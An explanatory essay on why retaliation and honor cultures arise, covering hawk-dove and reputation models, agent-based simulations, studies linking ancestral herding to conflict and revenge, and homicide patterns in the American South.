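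If the resource is worth 4 points and the loser of a fight loses 10, two hawks average (4 − 10) ÷ 2 = −3 points each. A hawk that meets a dove gets 4 and the dove gets 0, while two doves average 2 each. Hawks do well when they are rare and badly when they are common, so evolution leads to a mixture, here 40 percent hawks, and 16 percent of encounters are fights. A player who meets a hawk does better to back down and get 0 than to fight and average −3.

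In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), Maynard Smith and Price simulated several fighting strategies to explain why animals with dangerous weapons often settle disputes without serious injury. One was a "retaliator", which fights with restraint unless its opponent escalates. In the simple game above, two retaliators behave like doves and average 2 points each, but a hawk that enters a population of retaliators averages −3. Retaliators therefore keep hawks out without ever escalating first or acting more harshly than their attackers.

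Retaliators are vulnerable because doves score just as well as they do when there are no hawks. Doves can therefore multiply by chance, and once they make up more than five-sevenths of the population, a hawk earns more on average than the 2 points that doves and retaliators earn, so hawks can spread. Mild retaliation can deter attack, but evolution may not preserve it through a long peace when it goes unused.

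### Fighting over small offences

*Reputation and the evolution of conflict* (McElreath, 2003) added reputations to the hawk-dove game. In the model, as summarized in *Honor and Violence* (Thrasher and Handfield, 2018), each player has a reputation as tough or weak based on its behavior in earlier encounters, and others can consider this reputation when choosing whether to fight. Under some conditions, a strategy of attacking weak players and deferring to tough ones is evolutionarily stable, meaning that once it is common, no rare alternative does better.

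Reputation can make it worthwhile to fight over very little. Suppose a resource is worth 1 point, the loser of a fight loses 10, and the two sides are evenly matched. In a single encounter, fighting averages (1 − 10) ÷ 2 = −4.5 points, so backing down is better. Now suppose the winner also gains a reputation that brings 1 point in each of ten later contests, and anyone who loses or backs down gets nothing in them. Fighting then averages (1 + 10 − 10) ÷ 2 = +0.5 points. The disputed resource is only one of the 11 points the winner gains, so anyone who looks only at the resource will think the fight absurd.

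In this example, fighting is no longer better than backing down if there are fewer than ten later contests, if word of the victory doesn't spread, or if losing is much more dangerous. Fighting over trifles therefore makes sense when there is a long future with many possible challengers, news of past fights is accurate, and injuries are not too severe compared with the value of being left alone. Linquist's *Which evolutionary model best explains the culture of honour?* cites McElreath's work as formal support for the idea that reputation matters most where property is easy to steal and the law is far away.

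Fights can also become less common when owners are more willing to fight. In a simple example, a thief loses 1 point if the owner fights and gains between 0 and 4 points if the owner gives in, with all values equally common among thieves. Thieves know how likely owners are to fight, and they steal only if they expect to profit.

| Owners who would fight | Thieves who try | Fights per 100 opportunities |
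|---|---|---|
| 25% | 92% | 23 |
| 50% | 75% | 38 |
| 75% | 25% | 19 |
| 80% | 0% | 0 |

When few people resist theft, a small rise in resistance can lead to more fights, because most thieves still think theft is worth the risk. Once resistance is common enough, further increases deter so many thieves that the number of fights falls. A society in which everyone is ready to fight may therefore be more peaceful than one in which half are.

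An audience can also increase aggression. Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals* describes a hawk-dove model by the biologist Rufus Johnstone in which some animals watch others' contests. Johnstone found more aggression than in the standard game, because the winner of one contest was less likely to face a serious challenge in the next, which made winning more valuable. Many researchers had expected the opposite, because eavesdropping lets animals avoid dangerous opponents. In the table above, owners deter thieves because thieves already know how the owners will behave. When players must win fights to earn that reputation, they have another reason to fight.

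### Anger and the appearance of toughness

A threat to fight back deters only those who believe it. A calm victim who has lost 1 point to a thief, and would lose 4 more by retaliating, may do nothing, and thieves who foresee this will steal. Hirshleifer (1987) and Frank (1988) argued that emotions can solve this problem by making people carry out threats they would otherwise abandon. In Linquist's summary of Frank's argument, people who cannot restrain their anger will retaliate no matter how much they lose by it, and those who have seen them react furiously to an insult will be less likely to test them.

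A calm victim loses 1 point to each thief. A hot-tempered victim loses 5 points to each thief who steals anyway, 1 from the theft and 4 from retaliating, so a hot temper is worth having only if it deters more than four in five thieves. For this to work, thieves must recognize the temper in advance, as others must in the Center on Long-Term Risk's account of spite as a commitment device.

The argument explains why someone might retaliate at a loss, but not why the retaliation should be severe. If thieves could recognize someone whose temper would reliably lead him to take slightly more from them than they had gained, he would deter them as well as someone with a murderous temper. People may find it hard to adjust their anger that finely, but deterrence itself would not require the extra severity.

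People without such a temper can benefit by pretending to have one. Thrasher and Handfield explain this with a model that Kreps and Wilson (1982) used to show why a firm would fight a costly price war to keep out competitors. In the model, a series of challengers decide whether to encroach on an incumbent. Most incumbents are weak, meaning they lose more by fighting than by giving in. A few are tough and prefer to fight, either because they are strong or because they find retaliation rewarding. Challengers cannot tell which type they face.

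Suppose a challenger gains half a point if the incumbent gives in and loses half a point if the incumbent fights. The challenger will stay away if a fight seems more likely than not. A weak incumbent loses 1 point by fighting and gains half a point from each later challenger who stays away, so it gains more from deterring three challengers than it loses in one fight. If it gives in once, challengers learn that it is weak, and every later one will challenge it. Weak incumbents therefore fight until few challenges remain, then give in.

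A small number of vengeful individuals can thus lead a whole population to act as if it were vengeful. Tough and weak agents could behave the same way in earlier rounds. The test of letting an agent retaliate in a final round, against someone it will never meet again, would separate them, because only the tough ones would still retaliate.

Thrasher and Handfield use the model to explain several features of honor violence. Small affronts matter because they reveal who will fight. Thrasher and Handfield cite the sociologist Diego Gambetta's account of prisoners who test newcomers with minor violations. Feuds go back and forth because each attack puts the other family's reputation in doubt, so the family that was attacked last has the most reason to strike. For the same reason, feuds can last a long time without escalating.

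A different signaling model addresses violence that groups direct at their own members, including honor killings. A milder example is a professional association that expels a member for misconduct to show customers that it maintains standards. If a reliable group gains 10 points by winning outsiders' trust and an unreliable group gains 6, the group must lose between 6 and 10 points by punishing its member for outsiders to tell the two apart, because an unreliable group would still benefit from copying a punishment that lost it less than 6. The severity of the punishment therefore depends on what imitators stand to gain and may be unrelated to the offence.

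### A simulated honor culture

These models explain why one person might retaliate, but whether retaliation spreads depends on who else is in the population. Andrzej Nowak, Gelfand, Borkowski, Cohen and Hernandez (2016), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures*, built an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many simple agents follow fixed rules. The agents occupied a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns and interacted mostly with near neighbors. Each used one of four strategies, and all four were equally common at the start:

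- Aggressive agents attack those they think are weaker.
- Honor agents always fight back, even against stronger opponents, and occasionally start fights.
- Interest agents call the police when someone challenges them.
- Rational agents fight back if they think they are stronger and otherwise surrender.

Every agent has a strength and a reputation. Strength determines whether the agent survives and how likely it is to win a fight. Other agents can see only its reputation, and they are less likely to challenge an agent with a higher one. The outcome for a challenged agent depends on how it responds.

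| Target's response | Effect on its strength | Effect on its reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Fights and wins | Moderate loss | Large gain |
| Fights and loses | Larger loss | Moderate gain |
| Gives up | Small loss | Loss |
| Calls the police, who come | None | Larger loss than from giving up |
| Calls the police, who do not come | Large loss | Large loss |

Agents whose strength falls too low die, and new agents usually copy the strategy of one of the dead agent's contacts. The researchers varied the probability that the police intervene effectively (the reliability of the authorities) from 0 to 100 percent, and the share of maximum strength that an agent needs to survive (the toughness of the environment) from 5 to 60 percent. They ran 55,000 simulations of 50,000 steps each.

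Honor agents survived when the authorities were unreliable, even in very tough environments. When the police were effective more than half the time, honor agents nearly disappeared, even in mild environments. Aggressive agents thrived and declined under the same conditions as honor agents, and where both declined, interest agents and rational agents took over.

When police were effective only 5 percent of the time, no strategy won for good. Aggressive agents first spread among those who gave in or called for help. Honor agents then grew along the edges of the aggressive clusters, because their reputations deterred attacks and gave them time to build strength. Once the aggressive agents were nearly wiped out, rational agents replaced most of the honor agents, since being ready to fight stronger opponents was now less useful. With few honor agents left, aggressive ones returned. Nowak and colleagues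 compare this to the cycles of predators and prey, with the honor agents as the predators.

Two further experiments tested why honor agents succeed. With weak police and no honor agents in the model, only aggressive agents survived. When the model included honor agents but kept their reputations at the starting level, those agents almost died out and aggressive agents again took over. Fighting back regardless of the consequences helped honor agents only if others learned of it, as in the herder's calculation.

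The model is much weaker evidence that deterrence requires harsh retaliation, because honor agents differ from the rest in when they fight, not in how much harm they do, and no agent can choose a milder punishment. The rules also assume that a target who fights and loses gains reputation, while one who calls the police loses it. The simulation might favor different agents if onlookers admired people for going to court. The success of honor agents also doesn't show that a violent society does well as a whole. *Violence and Revenge in Egalitarian Societies* (Younger, 2005) simulated 100 agents who searched for food, shared, stole and reproduced, and found that violence and revenge made the population less likely to survive.

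### How harsher punishment changes a population

Hernandez and colleagues varied the severity of punishment directly. Their simulations contain four types of agent. Strong reciprocators cooperate and punish those who cheat them. Trusters cooperate and never punish. Exploitive egoists cheat, but punish others who fail to cooperate. Opportunists cheat trusters, never retaliate, and cooperate with anyone who might punish them just enough to avoid punishment. When two punishers come into conflict, they start a feud that harms both. Agents sometimes mistake cooperation for cheating, so even two strong reciprocators can end up feuding.

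To represent an honor culture, the researchers first required every punishment to exceed the gain from cheating. In later runs they dropped this requirement. The table shows the average makeup of the population after 30,000 turns.

| Punishment | Strong reciprocators | Trusters | Exploitive egoists | Opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater than the gain from cheating | 40.5% | 19.1% | 7.3% | 32.7% |
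| Smaller, but a feud is still worse than being cheated | 49.0% | 23.6% | 10.6% | 15.3% |
| So small that being cheated is worse than a feud | 64.5% | 20.6% | 11.4% | 2.8% |

Strong reciprocators did best when they punished mildly. Harsher punishment made feuds more damaging to the agents who punished, which left more room for opportunists, who never feud. Voluntary cooperation, meaning cooperation between two agents inclined to cooperate, also fell as punishment became harsher. Total cooperation fell too, even counting what opportunists offered out of fear.

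In the honor-culture simulation by Hernandez and colleagues, cooperation needed some punishment to survive, but more severe punishment reduced it. When they removed strong reciprocators, trusters died out and only opportunists and egoists were left. Strong reciprocators depend on opportunists in turn. Without opportunists, trusters made up 78.6 percent of the population and strong reciprocators only 3.5 percent, because agents willing to punish suffer losses in feuds that trusters avoid.

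An experiment with 418 people gave similar results. In each of 50 rounds, participants chose among the four strategies, playing for money against computer players they believed were people. As the researchers raised the severity of punishment from low to high, strong reciprocity fell from 30 to 18 percent of choices, and opportunism rose from 48 to 58 percent. Opportunism was more popular than the simulation predicted, perhaps because people dislike risk.

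The simulation may make mild punishment look better than it is. Under its basic payoffs, opportunists appease anyone who punishes, even when the punishment is smaller than the gain from cheating. A real opportunist would presumably cheat in that case, so the finding that punishment below the gain from cheating works best is less secure than the finding that severe punishment makes feuds ruinous. Each run also uses one preset severity for all agents, so the simulation shows how severity affects a population but not which severity would evolve if agents could choose their own.

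The same payoffs can also produce different cultures depending on the initial mix of types. In runs that began with random proportions of the four types, opportunists ended up ahead of strong reciprocators when strong reciprocators started at 12 percent of the population or less.

### When severity brings no benefit

The explanations of honor so far all rely on some benefit to the people who retaliate. Linquist compares four evolutionary explanations, including one that doesn't require such a benefit. In this account, which he calls memetic, honor norms spread because people readily pass them on, whether or not the norms help those who follow them. Norms that spread this way could become more extreme than is useful. For instance, if young men admired and copied whoever took the fiercest revenge, revenge could keep getting fiercer long after the added fierceness had stopped deterring more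 people.

The other three explanations tie honor to its usefulness in particular environments. Evolutionary psychologists propose an inherited mechanism that makes people quicker to anger where a damaged reputation would lose them resources. If they are right, tempers should change soon after herders become farmers. Dual inheritance theory combines inherited dispositions with a small number of cultural practices that can vary independently. Linquist's preferred explanation, cultural niche construction, involves many norms and practices that reinforce one another, such as raising boys to fight and shaming men who back down. If so, removing one would do little to reduce aggression.

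Linquist tested these ideas in a pilot study of 8,441 passages that anthropologists had written about 18 cultures. Quarrels and insults within the group accounted for 34.5 percent of the passages on herding peoples, compared with 19.2 percent for small-scale farmers and 23 percent for intensive farmers. Under the memetic account, in which honor norms spread regardless of their usefulness, aggression should be no more common among herders than among farmers. Linquist concluded that this account fails and that niche construction fits best, although he stressed that the study was mainly meant to demonstrate a method.

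The evidence is thin, because only five of the cultures were herders and the difference barely reached statistical significance. Linquist compared 18 categories of passage, so about one would be expected to reach significance by chance, though he had predicted this difference. Passages on assault and other offences against the person showed no significant difference. More importantly, the study counted how often anthropologists wrote about quarrels and did not measure how harshly people retaliated. Even if herding makes people quicker to take offence, the severity of their revenge could still have drifted far above what deterrence requires.

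A norm can also outlive the conditions that made it useful. Linquist separates why an honor culture arose from why it continues, and he accepts that cultural inertia might explain why it continues. Thrasher and Handfield suggest how this could happen even among people who calculate carefully. Once everyone expects a costly signal, a family that stops sending it looks unreliable and loses marriages or alliances, even if the danger that justified it has passed. Like two grim-trigger players after an accidental defection, the families would all gain by stopping together, but none has a reason to stop first.

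## Herding and farming societies compared

The best-known example of a revenge norm that may have outlived its purpose comes from herding societies. Cattle and sheep are valuable, and a thief can lead away in one night a herd that took a family years to build, but he can't take a farmer's land. Herds also need a lot of pasture, which spreads families out, often over dry or mountainous country that police and courts barely reach. A herder there has to deter thieves himself, and a reputation for violence helps. He therefore raises his sons to answer theft and insults with force, and they raise theirs the same way, even after the family has sold its animals and moved to a town with police.

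The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen developed this hypothesis most fully, in a 1996 book. They wanted to explain why white men in the American South so often killed one another over arguments. As Uskul and Cross (2020) describe in *Socio-Ecological Roots of Cultures of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen traced the pattern to Scots-Irish settlers from the herding country of northern England and Scotland. They relied mainly on fieldwork in East Africa for the claim that herding itself makes people aggressive.

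Like Frank's argument about anger, the hypothesis explains why people take revenge but not why the revenge should be severe.

### Livelihood and culture in East Africa

In the 1960s the anthropologist Walter Goldschmidt led a study of four East African peoples, the Pokot, Sebei, Hehe and Kamba. Each included both farmers and herders, so his team could compare people who shared a culture but made their living differently. Goldschmidt expected herders to be brave, independent and quick to act, partly because they had to fight off raiders.

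His colleague Robert Edgerton gave psychological tests to about sixty farmers and sixty herders in each of the four peoples. Uskul and Cross summarize the results as showing that herders were more independent, aggressive, self-reliant and tough. Their summary leaves out a finding that Moritz (2008) includes in *A Critical Examination of Honor Cultures and Herding Societies in Africa*, that herders resembled the farmers of their own people more than they resembled the herders of the other three.

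Edgerton's tests also did not measure how much harm people did when wronged. Figueredo, Tal and colleagues (2004), in *Farmers, herders, and fishers*, consider his most important finding to be that herders expressed aggression directly and farmers indirectly. A farmer who secretly ruins a neighbor's reputation may do more harm than a herder who hits his neighbor. Figueredo and colleagues also note that researchers have since questioned some of Edgerton's instruments, such as the Rorschach inkblot test, but think the overall picture holds up.

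Edgerton could not tell whether the differences came from the danger of raids or from the daily work of looking after animals. In 1976, Bolton and colleagues tried to separate the two by studying eighteen children aged five to seven in two Peruvian villages. All the families both farmed and herded, but nine of the children mainly did farm tasks and nine mainly looked after the animals. The two groups already differed in personality in much the way Edgerton's adults had. Since all the children came from the same kind of household, the researchers concluded that the work caused the differences, not the need to defend herds.

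Eighteen children is a very small sample, but Moritz finds the same explanation plausible for the FulBe Mare'en, cattle herders in northern Cameroon among whom he did fieldwork. From a young age, FulBe boys control calves as heavy as themselves, and by the age of seven to nine they take cattle into the bush without an adult. This work could make a boy bold and domineering without teaching him that an insult requires revenge. Moritz therefore distinguishes between a "pastoral personality", which comes from the work, and an "honor psychology", which children learn from people who expect them to defend their honor. He argues that the reindeer-herding Saami of northern Europe have the pastoral personality without the honor code, and that an honor code also exists in inner-city Philadelphia, where people don't herd animals.

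### Ancestral herding around the world

*Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor* (Cao, Enke and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of the hypothesis. It uses the Ethnographic Atlas, a database that describes, as far as the records allow, how 1,265 ethnic groups lived before industrialization. For 1,127 of these groups, the paper calculates the share of their living that came from herding. A group that got 40 percent of its living from animals, mainly cattle, scores 0.4. A group that got the same share from pigs scores 0, because pigs don't need to be taken to pasture, where they would be easier to steal.

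The average score is 0.14, and only about one group in twenty scores above 0.5. Most comparisons are therefore between groups that kept some livestock and groups that kept somewhat more, and few involve pure herders.

Cao and colleagues then matched these groups to more than 7,000 present-day languages and dialects. They matched by language because people move, so Portuguese speakers in Brazil, for instance, count as descendants of the Portuguese. For each language group, they counted the armed clashes in its territory from 1989 to 2016 that killed at least one person, using a database of such events. Most clashes were small, and the median death toll among those that involved the state was two. They compared only language groups within the same country, so differences between countries in government or average income cannot explain the results.

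Groups whose ancestors got about 15 percentage points more of their living from herding (one standard deviation) had 0.10 standard deviations more conflict. Cao and colleagues put this at about 0.13 additional clashes per group over nearly three decades, or roughly one more for every eight groups. The relationship is statistically significant, but ancestral herding accounts for at most about 1 percent of the variation in conflict.

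Attitudes follow a similar pattern. In the Global Preferences Survey, people in 76 countries rated from 0 to 10 how willing they were to punish someone who treated them unfairly, to punish someone who treated others unfairly, and to take revenge for a serious injustice at the first opportunity, even at a cost to themselves. The survey did not record ethnicity, so Cao and colleagues used the average ancestral herding of each respondent's region. People in regions with one standard deviation more ancestral herding were, on average, 0.07 standard deviations more willing to punish and take revenge. If we picked one person at random from each of two regions that differed by this much, the person from the region with more herding would be the more willing in about 52 out of 100 such pairs.

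The revenge question comes closest to measuring vengefulness, and its link with herding was the weakest of the three. An increase of one standard deviation in herding was associated with a revenge score about a seventh of a point higher, which falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Willingness to punish on behalf of others rose by about a fifth of a point, almost exactly as much as willingness to punish for oneself. The survey may therefore partly measure a general readiness to enforce fairness rather than a wish to get even.

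Cao and colleagues also looked for signs of an honor culture in the past. Using a catalog of motifs in traditional folktales, they found that ideas such as violence, retaliation and punishment were more common in the tales of herding peoples. Words like "defend" and "punishment" can also describe a working court system, so the researchers had the language model GPT-4o judge each motif in context and got similar results. In a separate sample of 60 societies, peoples who herded more were more accepting of violence, but mostly toward people outside their own local community.

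The main estimates have changed little since the first version, *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor* (Cao, Enke and colleagues, 2021), although the controls and some measures are different. The table gives the increase in each outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in herding.

| Outcome | 2021 version | 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 0.10 | 0.10 |
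| Willingness to punish and take revenge | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Violence and revenge in folklore | 0.11 to 0.18 | 0.12 to 0.17 |

### Whether herding came first

These correlations would also appear if violent peoples had been more likely to take up herding. In 2021 Cao and colleagues argued that whether a people herded had depended largely on their land. Grass grows where crops won't, and a measure of how well each territory suited herding had a correlation of 0.59 with how much its people herded. They took this to mean that the vast majority of the variation in herding had ecological origins.

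However, a correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about 35 percent of the variation. Errors in the old records probably lower the figure, as the researchers point out, but other causes could still explain much of the variation. The 2025 revision no longer relies on the argument because of a more basic problem. The suitability measure predicts where people herded, and its makers fitted it to data on where they did herd. If warlike peoples had tended to become herders in certain kinds of terrain, the measure would reflect that tendency as well as the effects of soil and climate. It also doesn't cover the Americas, so using it would exclude more than a third of the study's sample.

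Even a perfect measure of land's suitability for herding would rule out only reverse causation. Dry, remote land might favor herding and also have more conflict for a separate reason, such as government neglect.

The revision instead controls for many other possible causes, including population density, rugged terrain, religion and political exclusion, and the estimate hardly changes. By a standard calculation, unmeasured factors would have to matter at least four times as much as the measured ones to explain away the link with conflict. This is good evidence against factors that resemble the measured ones, but weaker evidence against factors such as the reach of local courts, which the study does not measure directly and which is part of the herding hypothesis itself. Uskul and Cross report that the criminologist Irshad Altheimer, in a comparison of 51 nations that did not rely on herding,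 found that scarce resources combined with weak law enforcement predicted homicide better than inequality or ethnic diversity did.

### Retaliation, raids and drought

More conflict does not necessarily mean more revenge, so the main addition to the 2025 revision is a set of tests of whether the extra clashes are retaliation.

In the simplest of these tests, Cao and colleagues checked whether there had been a clash in the previous year. Groups with more ancestral herding had no more conflict than other groups after a peaceful year, but clearly more after a year with at least one clash. When the researchers divided time into ten-day periods, the difference was largest in the first ten days after a clash and had almost disappeared by about the fortieth day. Revenge would produce this pattern, especially if, as some anthropologists report, avengers hurry so that the enemy knows what the attack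 is for.

But fights would also last longer wherever nobody could stop them. Two districts could have equally vengeful people and equally frequent first attacks, but second attacks would be more common in the one without elders or judges whom both sides trust. The data record where clashes happened and who took part, but the analysis doesn't show that the group with the herding ancestors struck back. More than three-quarters of the clashes involved the government, so the army may have carried out some of the follow-up attacks.

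The researchers also searched about 130,000 descriptions of clashes in Africa for words related to revenge, retaliation and punishment, and found them in 1,973. Groups with more ancestral herding were much more likely to have had at least one clash described with these words, but no more likely to have had only clashes described without them. Cao and colleagues conclude that herding is linked specifically to revenge, not to conflict in general.

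Groups with more clashes have more chances for a description to mention revenge, which weakens this test. If 1.5 percent of descriptions mention it, a group with 10 clashes has a 14 percent chance of at least one mention, and a group with 100 clashes has a 78 percent chance. Herding could therefore predict a mention of revenge simply because it predicts more clashes. A further check avoids this problem by comparing individual clashes. Descriptions that mention herders are more likely to mention revenge, even after accounting for the description's length, country, year and source. This is better evidence, but it concerns people who herd now, and reporters may expect herders to be vengeful.

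Herders also fight for reasons other than revenge. Moritz points out that African herders have historically raided other groups to rebuild their herds after heavy losses. A family that has lost its cattle to disease and takes someone else's is exploiting its victims, not retaliating against them. If the victims raid back, they are retaliating, but they may also be restocking. A count of violent events does not separate these motives.

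In other cases the fighting starts because a cooperative arrangement breaks down. *Transhumant Pastoralism, Climate Change and Conflict in Africa* (McGuirk and Nunn, 2024) is about herders who move with the seasons. In a normal year, these herders keep their animals on poor grazing land during the rains, while farmers grow crops on better land. After the harvest, the herders bring their animals to feed on the empty fields, and the farmers get manure in return. If the rains fail, the grazing runs out early and the herders arrive while the crops are still standing.

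McGuirk and Nunn divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometers wide and compared rainfall with conflict from 1989 to 2018. When rainfall in a typical migrating herding group's territory fell by one standard deviation, the yearly risk of conflict in a nearby square rose from 3.5 to 4.3 percent, an increase of about 24 percent. The same shortfall in the territory of neighbors who did not migrate with herds raised the risk by only about 2 percent, which could be due to chance. The extra conflicts happened on farmland and during the growing season, as we would expect if animals in the crops caused them.

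This account doesn't depend on either group having an honor code. Two groups that benefit from each other every year are playing something like a repeated game. A drought leads one of them to do real damage unintentionally. McGuirk and Nunn suggest that groups who think droughts are rare may hold back to protect the relationship, while groups who expect more droughts have a less valuable relationship to protect. They also found that the effect of low rainfall shrank toward zero where migrating herders had a larger share of power in national government. Aid projects made little difference. Perhaps groups with political power can settle a dispute over ruined crops without fighting, though the countries that share power may differ in other ways.

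Drought does not explain the results of Cao and colleagues. The clashes they studied took place inside the territory of people with herding ancestors, whereas those McGuirk and Nunn studied took place in neighboring farmland. Cao and colleagues found the link between herding and conflict during and outside the growing season, and in most of their tests they found it among peoples who did not migrate.

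### Whose reputation protects the herd

A herder's reputation for revenge can protect him only from thieves who know who he is. Moritz argues that it works against neighbors but usually fails in Africa, where the main threat to most herders comes from other ethnic groups. A raider from far away can't tell one owner from another, but he may know that their ethnic group fights back, and then the group's reputation protects the herders.

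The two situations call for different kinds of retaliation. Among the Sarakatsani, shepherds in Greece, each man had to respond violently to insults to show that he could defend his flock. The Turkana of East Africa defend themselves together against raids by the Pokot, and when one of their own steals livestock, a council of elders banishes him. Because the council punishes theft within the group, an individual has less need to look dangerous to his neighbors, though the Turkana are no gentler than the Sarakatsani toward outsiders. This fits the sample of 60 societies, in which herding was associated with accepting violence mainly against outsiders.

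The FulBe Mare'en vary their response with the thief, and Moritz describes it as "always measured".

| Who steals the cattle | Usual response |
|---|---|
| Raiders from a neighboring people, the Musgum | Fight them off |
| Heavily armed robbers | Flee if possible |
| Former employees | Catch them and take them to the police |
| Other FulBe | Social sanctions |
| Herders who steal from an absent owner's herd | Tolerate it |

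The FulBe's violence is "measured" in that they save it for thieves whom nothing else would stop, though fights with raiders often end in deaths on both sides. Among the FulBe, a man who loses his temper over an insult loses honor. He gains more by ignoring it, perhaps finding some other way to retaliate much later. Eguchi, an earlier ethnographer of the same region, reported that a third of the inmates of one prison were there for stabbing to death someone who had insulted their mother, but Moritz found no such code among the herders he knew. Because these accounts of related communities differ so much, a single herding score for a whole people must leave out a good deal of variation.

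Honor culture may not depend on herding either. Nisbett and Cohen thought hunter-gatherers would have no honor culture, since they own little worth stealing. Figueredo and colleagues doubted that this applied to settled fishing communities, whose waters are valuable and hard to guard. They gave a questionnaire to students in three regions of Mexico and three of Costa Rica, where most people had traditionally farmed, herded or fished. The students read descriptions of people taking revenge and rated each response from −3 (the person did much more than they should have) to +3 (much less). In one item a woman throws trash into the yard of a neighbor who had thrown trash into hers, and in another she shoots a man who sexually assaulted her sister.

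| Traditional livelihood of the region | Mexico | Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | −1.05 | −1.12 |
| Herding | −0.90 | −0.80 |
| Fishing | −0.69 | −0.94 |

Students from farming regions disapproved of revenge more than students from herding and fishing regions, who were about equally tolerant of it. But every average was close to −1, meaning the typical student everywhere thought the avengers had gone slightly too far. The largest gap between herding and farming regions in the same country was about a third of a point on a scale that spans six points.

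Both farming samples came from capital cities, Mexico City and San José, while all the others came from provincial towns. Students in a capital may disapprove of revenge because they grew up near police and courts, or because big-city universities attract different people, regardless of whether their ancestors farmed or herded. The students could therefore differ in ways that their societies did not, although Figueredo and colleagues could think of no plausible reason why they would.

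If the result for fishers is right, property that is hard to guard encourages revenge, and herds are only one example. The revenge need not be violent. Figueredo and colleagues mention the lobster fishers of Maine, who control their fishing waters in groups without help from the state. A newcomer who sets traps in the wrong place can expect to find them cut, which loses him his equipment and gives him a good reason to leave.

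### Revenge and the minimum deterrent

The comparisons suggest that people whose ancestors herded are, on average, slightly more inclined toward revenge, though herding peoples differ widely. They don't show whether herders retaliate more than deterrence requires, because the conditions that are supposed to make herders vengeful also increase the amount of retaliation needed for deterrence.

If victims identify one cattle thief in ten but one grain thief in two, and thieves keep whatever they take, the smallest penalty that would deter theft is just over ten times the value of a stolen animal but just over twice the value of stolen grain. To tell whether retaliation exceeded what deterrence required, researchers would need to know what thieves gained, how often victims identified them and how much harm victims did in return, but none of these studies has data on all three.

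The conflict data come closest to showing whether herding societies retaliate disproportionately, but they are ambiguous. Cao and colleagues found that herding was associated with more deaths from conflict and with longer conflicts. The death counts are totals, so they rise with the number of clashes even if no single clash is deadlier. Longer conflicts could reflect retaliation that continued after the other side had stopped, which would be excessive, but the data don't show whether the other side had stopped.

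The finding that herding groups have no more conflict than others after a peaceful year is just as hard to interpret. Cao and colleagues suggest that a reputation for revenge deters attacks, and that violence breaks out only when someone misjudges or ignores the threat. If herds attract more thieves than fields do, an equal number of first attacks would mean that the threat was deterring some of them. If they don't, the threat isn't preventing attacks, because groups without it are attacked no more often. In either case, a milder threat might have had the same effect.

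The best hint of excessive retaliation comes from people who no longer herd. In an intermediate draft of their study, Cao, Enke and colleagues (2022) argue that cultures change in small steps, so the effects of an old environment can last after it has stopped mattering. The link between ancestral herding and conflict remains when the researchers control for how much land is used for herding today. Someone whose property is as easy to guard as the neighbors', and who lives as close to the police, has no greater need to deter thieves. Any additional readiness for revenge inherited from herding ancestors would therefore be more than deterrence requires, but based on the survey, it would be only about 0.07 standard deviations.

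## Homicide records, law enforcement and the value of a violent reputation

A survey measures what people say about revenge, and a difference of 0.07 standard deviations in their answers could correspond to a larger or smaller difference in what they do. Homicide records reflect what people do more directly, and police count killings more completely than lesser assaults. Killing a man over an insult is also about as disproportionate as retaliation can be. Nisbett and Cohen therefore based much of their case for a Southern culture of honor on homicide in the United States.

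They separated killings that grew out of arguments from those committed during another felony, such as a robbery or burglary. A culture of honor should make only the first kind more common, because a robber who shoots a shopkeeper isn't defending his reputation. They found this pattern among white men in the rural areas and small towns of the South.

### Killings over arguments

*Culture, Social Organization, and Patterns of Violence* (Cohen, 1998) compares county homicide rates in the South and West, where Cohen argues that honor norms survive, with those in the rest of the United States, which he calls the North. The rates are based on FBI reports on homicides from 1980 to 1983 and include only those that police attributed to non-Hispanic white men aged 15 to 39, the ages at which men compete hardest for status. Cohen also split the counties by residential stability, using the shares of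 residents who had lived in the same house and the same county five years earlier.

| Killings per 100,000 white men aged 15 to 39 | North | South and West | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments, more stable counties | 4.7 | 22.8 | 4.9 |
| Arguments, less stable counties | 6.7 | 18.3 | 2.7 |
| Felonies, more stable counties | 2.7 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Felonies, less stable counties | 2.8 | 8.8 | 3.1 |

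The more stable counties fit the theory well. In those counties, men in the South and West killed over arguments nearly five times as often as men in the North, but the gap in felony killings was much smaller. The less stable counties fit badly, because felony killings were about three times as common in the South and West, a slightly larger ratio than for arguments. In their 1996 book, Nisbett and Cohen reported that felony killings were no more common in the South and West. In Cohen's later figures they were more common, though the difference in killings per 100,000 men was still larger for arguments.

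In the South and West, argument killings were more common in settled counties, although criminologists usually expect settled communities to restrain violence. In the North they were slightly less common in settled counties, but that difference could be due to chance. Cohen found the same regional pattern when he compared counties with more and fewer traditional families. He attributes this to close communities enforcing their norms well, whatever those norms are, and to some Southern and Western communities expecting a man to answer an insult with force. The models of reputation also suggest that a man who will live among the same people for decades has more to gain from being thought tough than one who will soon move away.

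People in these regions also seem to judge a man less harshly for violence. Cohen describes a field experiment in which he and Nisbett sent employers job applications from a man who had killed someone in a bar fight. Southern and Western employers replied more warmly than Northern ones. In surveys, Southerners and Westerners were no more approving of violence in general than Northerners, but they were more willing to endorse it as a defense against insults and threats.

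The homicide categories are rough. "Arguments" include drunken brawls, lovers' triangles and disputes over money, and the rates don't show whether the killer started the quarrel or was avenging an insult. Whether a fight ends in death also depends on whether someone has a gun and how far away the hospital is. Two regions with equally vengeful men could have different homicide rates, so the fivefold gap is an uncertain guide to how much harm Southern men meant to do.

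### Poverty, status and slavery

Heat, gun laws and distant hospitals affect everyone in a region, but the Southern difference is largely confined to white people. *A History of Violence* (Grosjean, 2014) reports that white people in the Deep South committed homicide at 2.8 times the rate of white people in the Northern states between 1980 and 2007. The ratio for Black people was 1.4, and the gap for Black people has not been statistically significant since the end of the 1980s. Nisbett and Cohen took this pattern as evidence that white Southern culture was the cause. But many Black families in Northern cities had moved there from the South within a few generations and may have brought Southern norms with them, which makes the comparison less decisive.

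Researchers have found it harder to show that herding is the source of that culture. Uskul and Cross list studies on both sides. Reaves (1992), and later Messner, Baller and Zevenbergen, found that white men committed substantially more homicides in the historically herding parts of the South than in the farming parts. Chu, Rivera and Loftin (2000) found no discernible excess of homicide in herding regions once they accounted for how poverty was distributed among white people.

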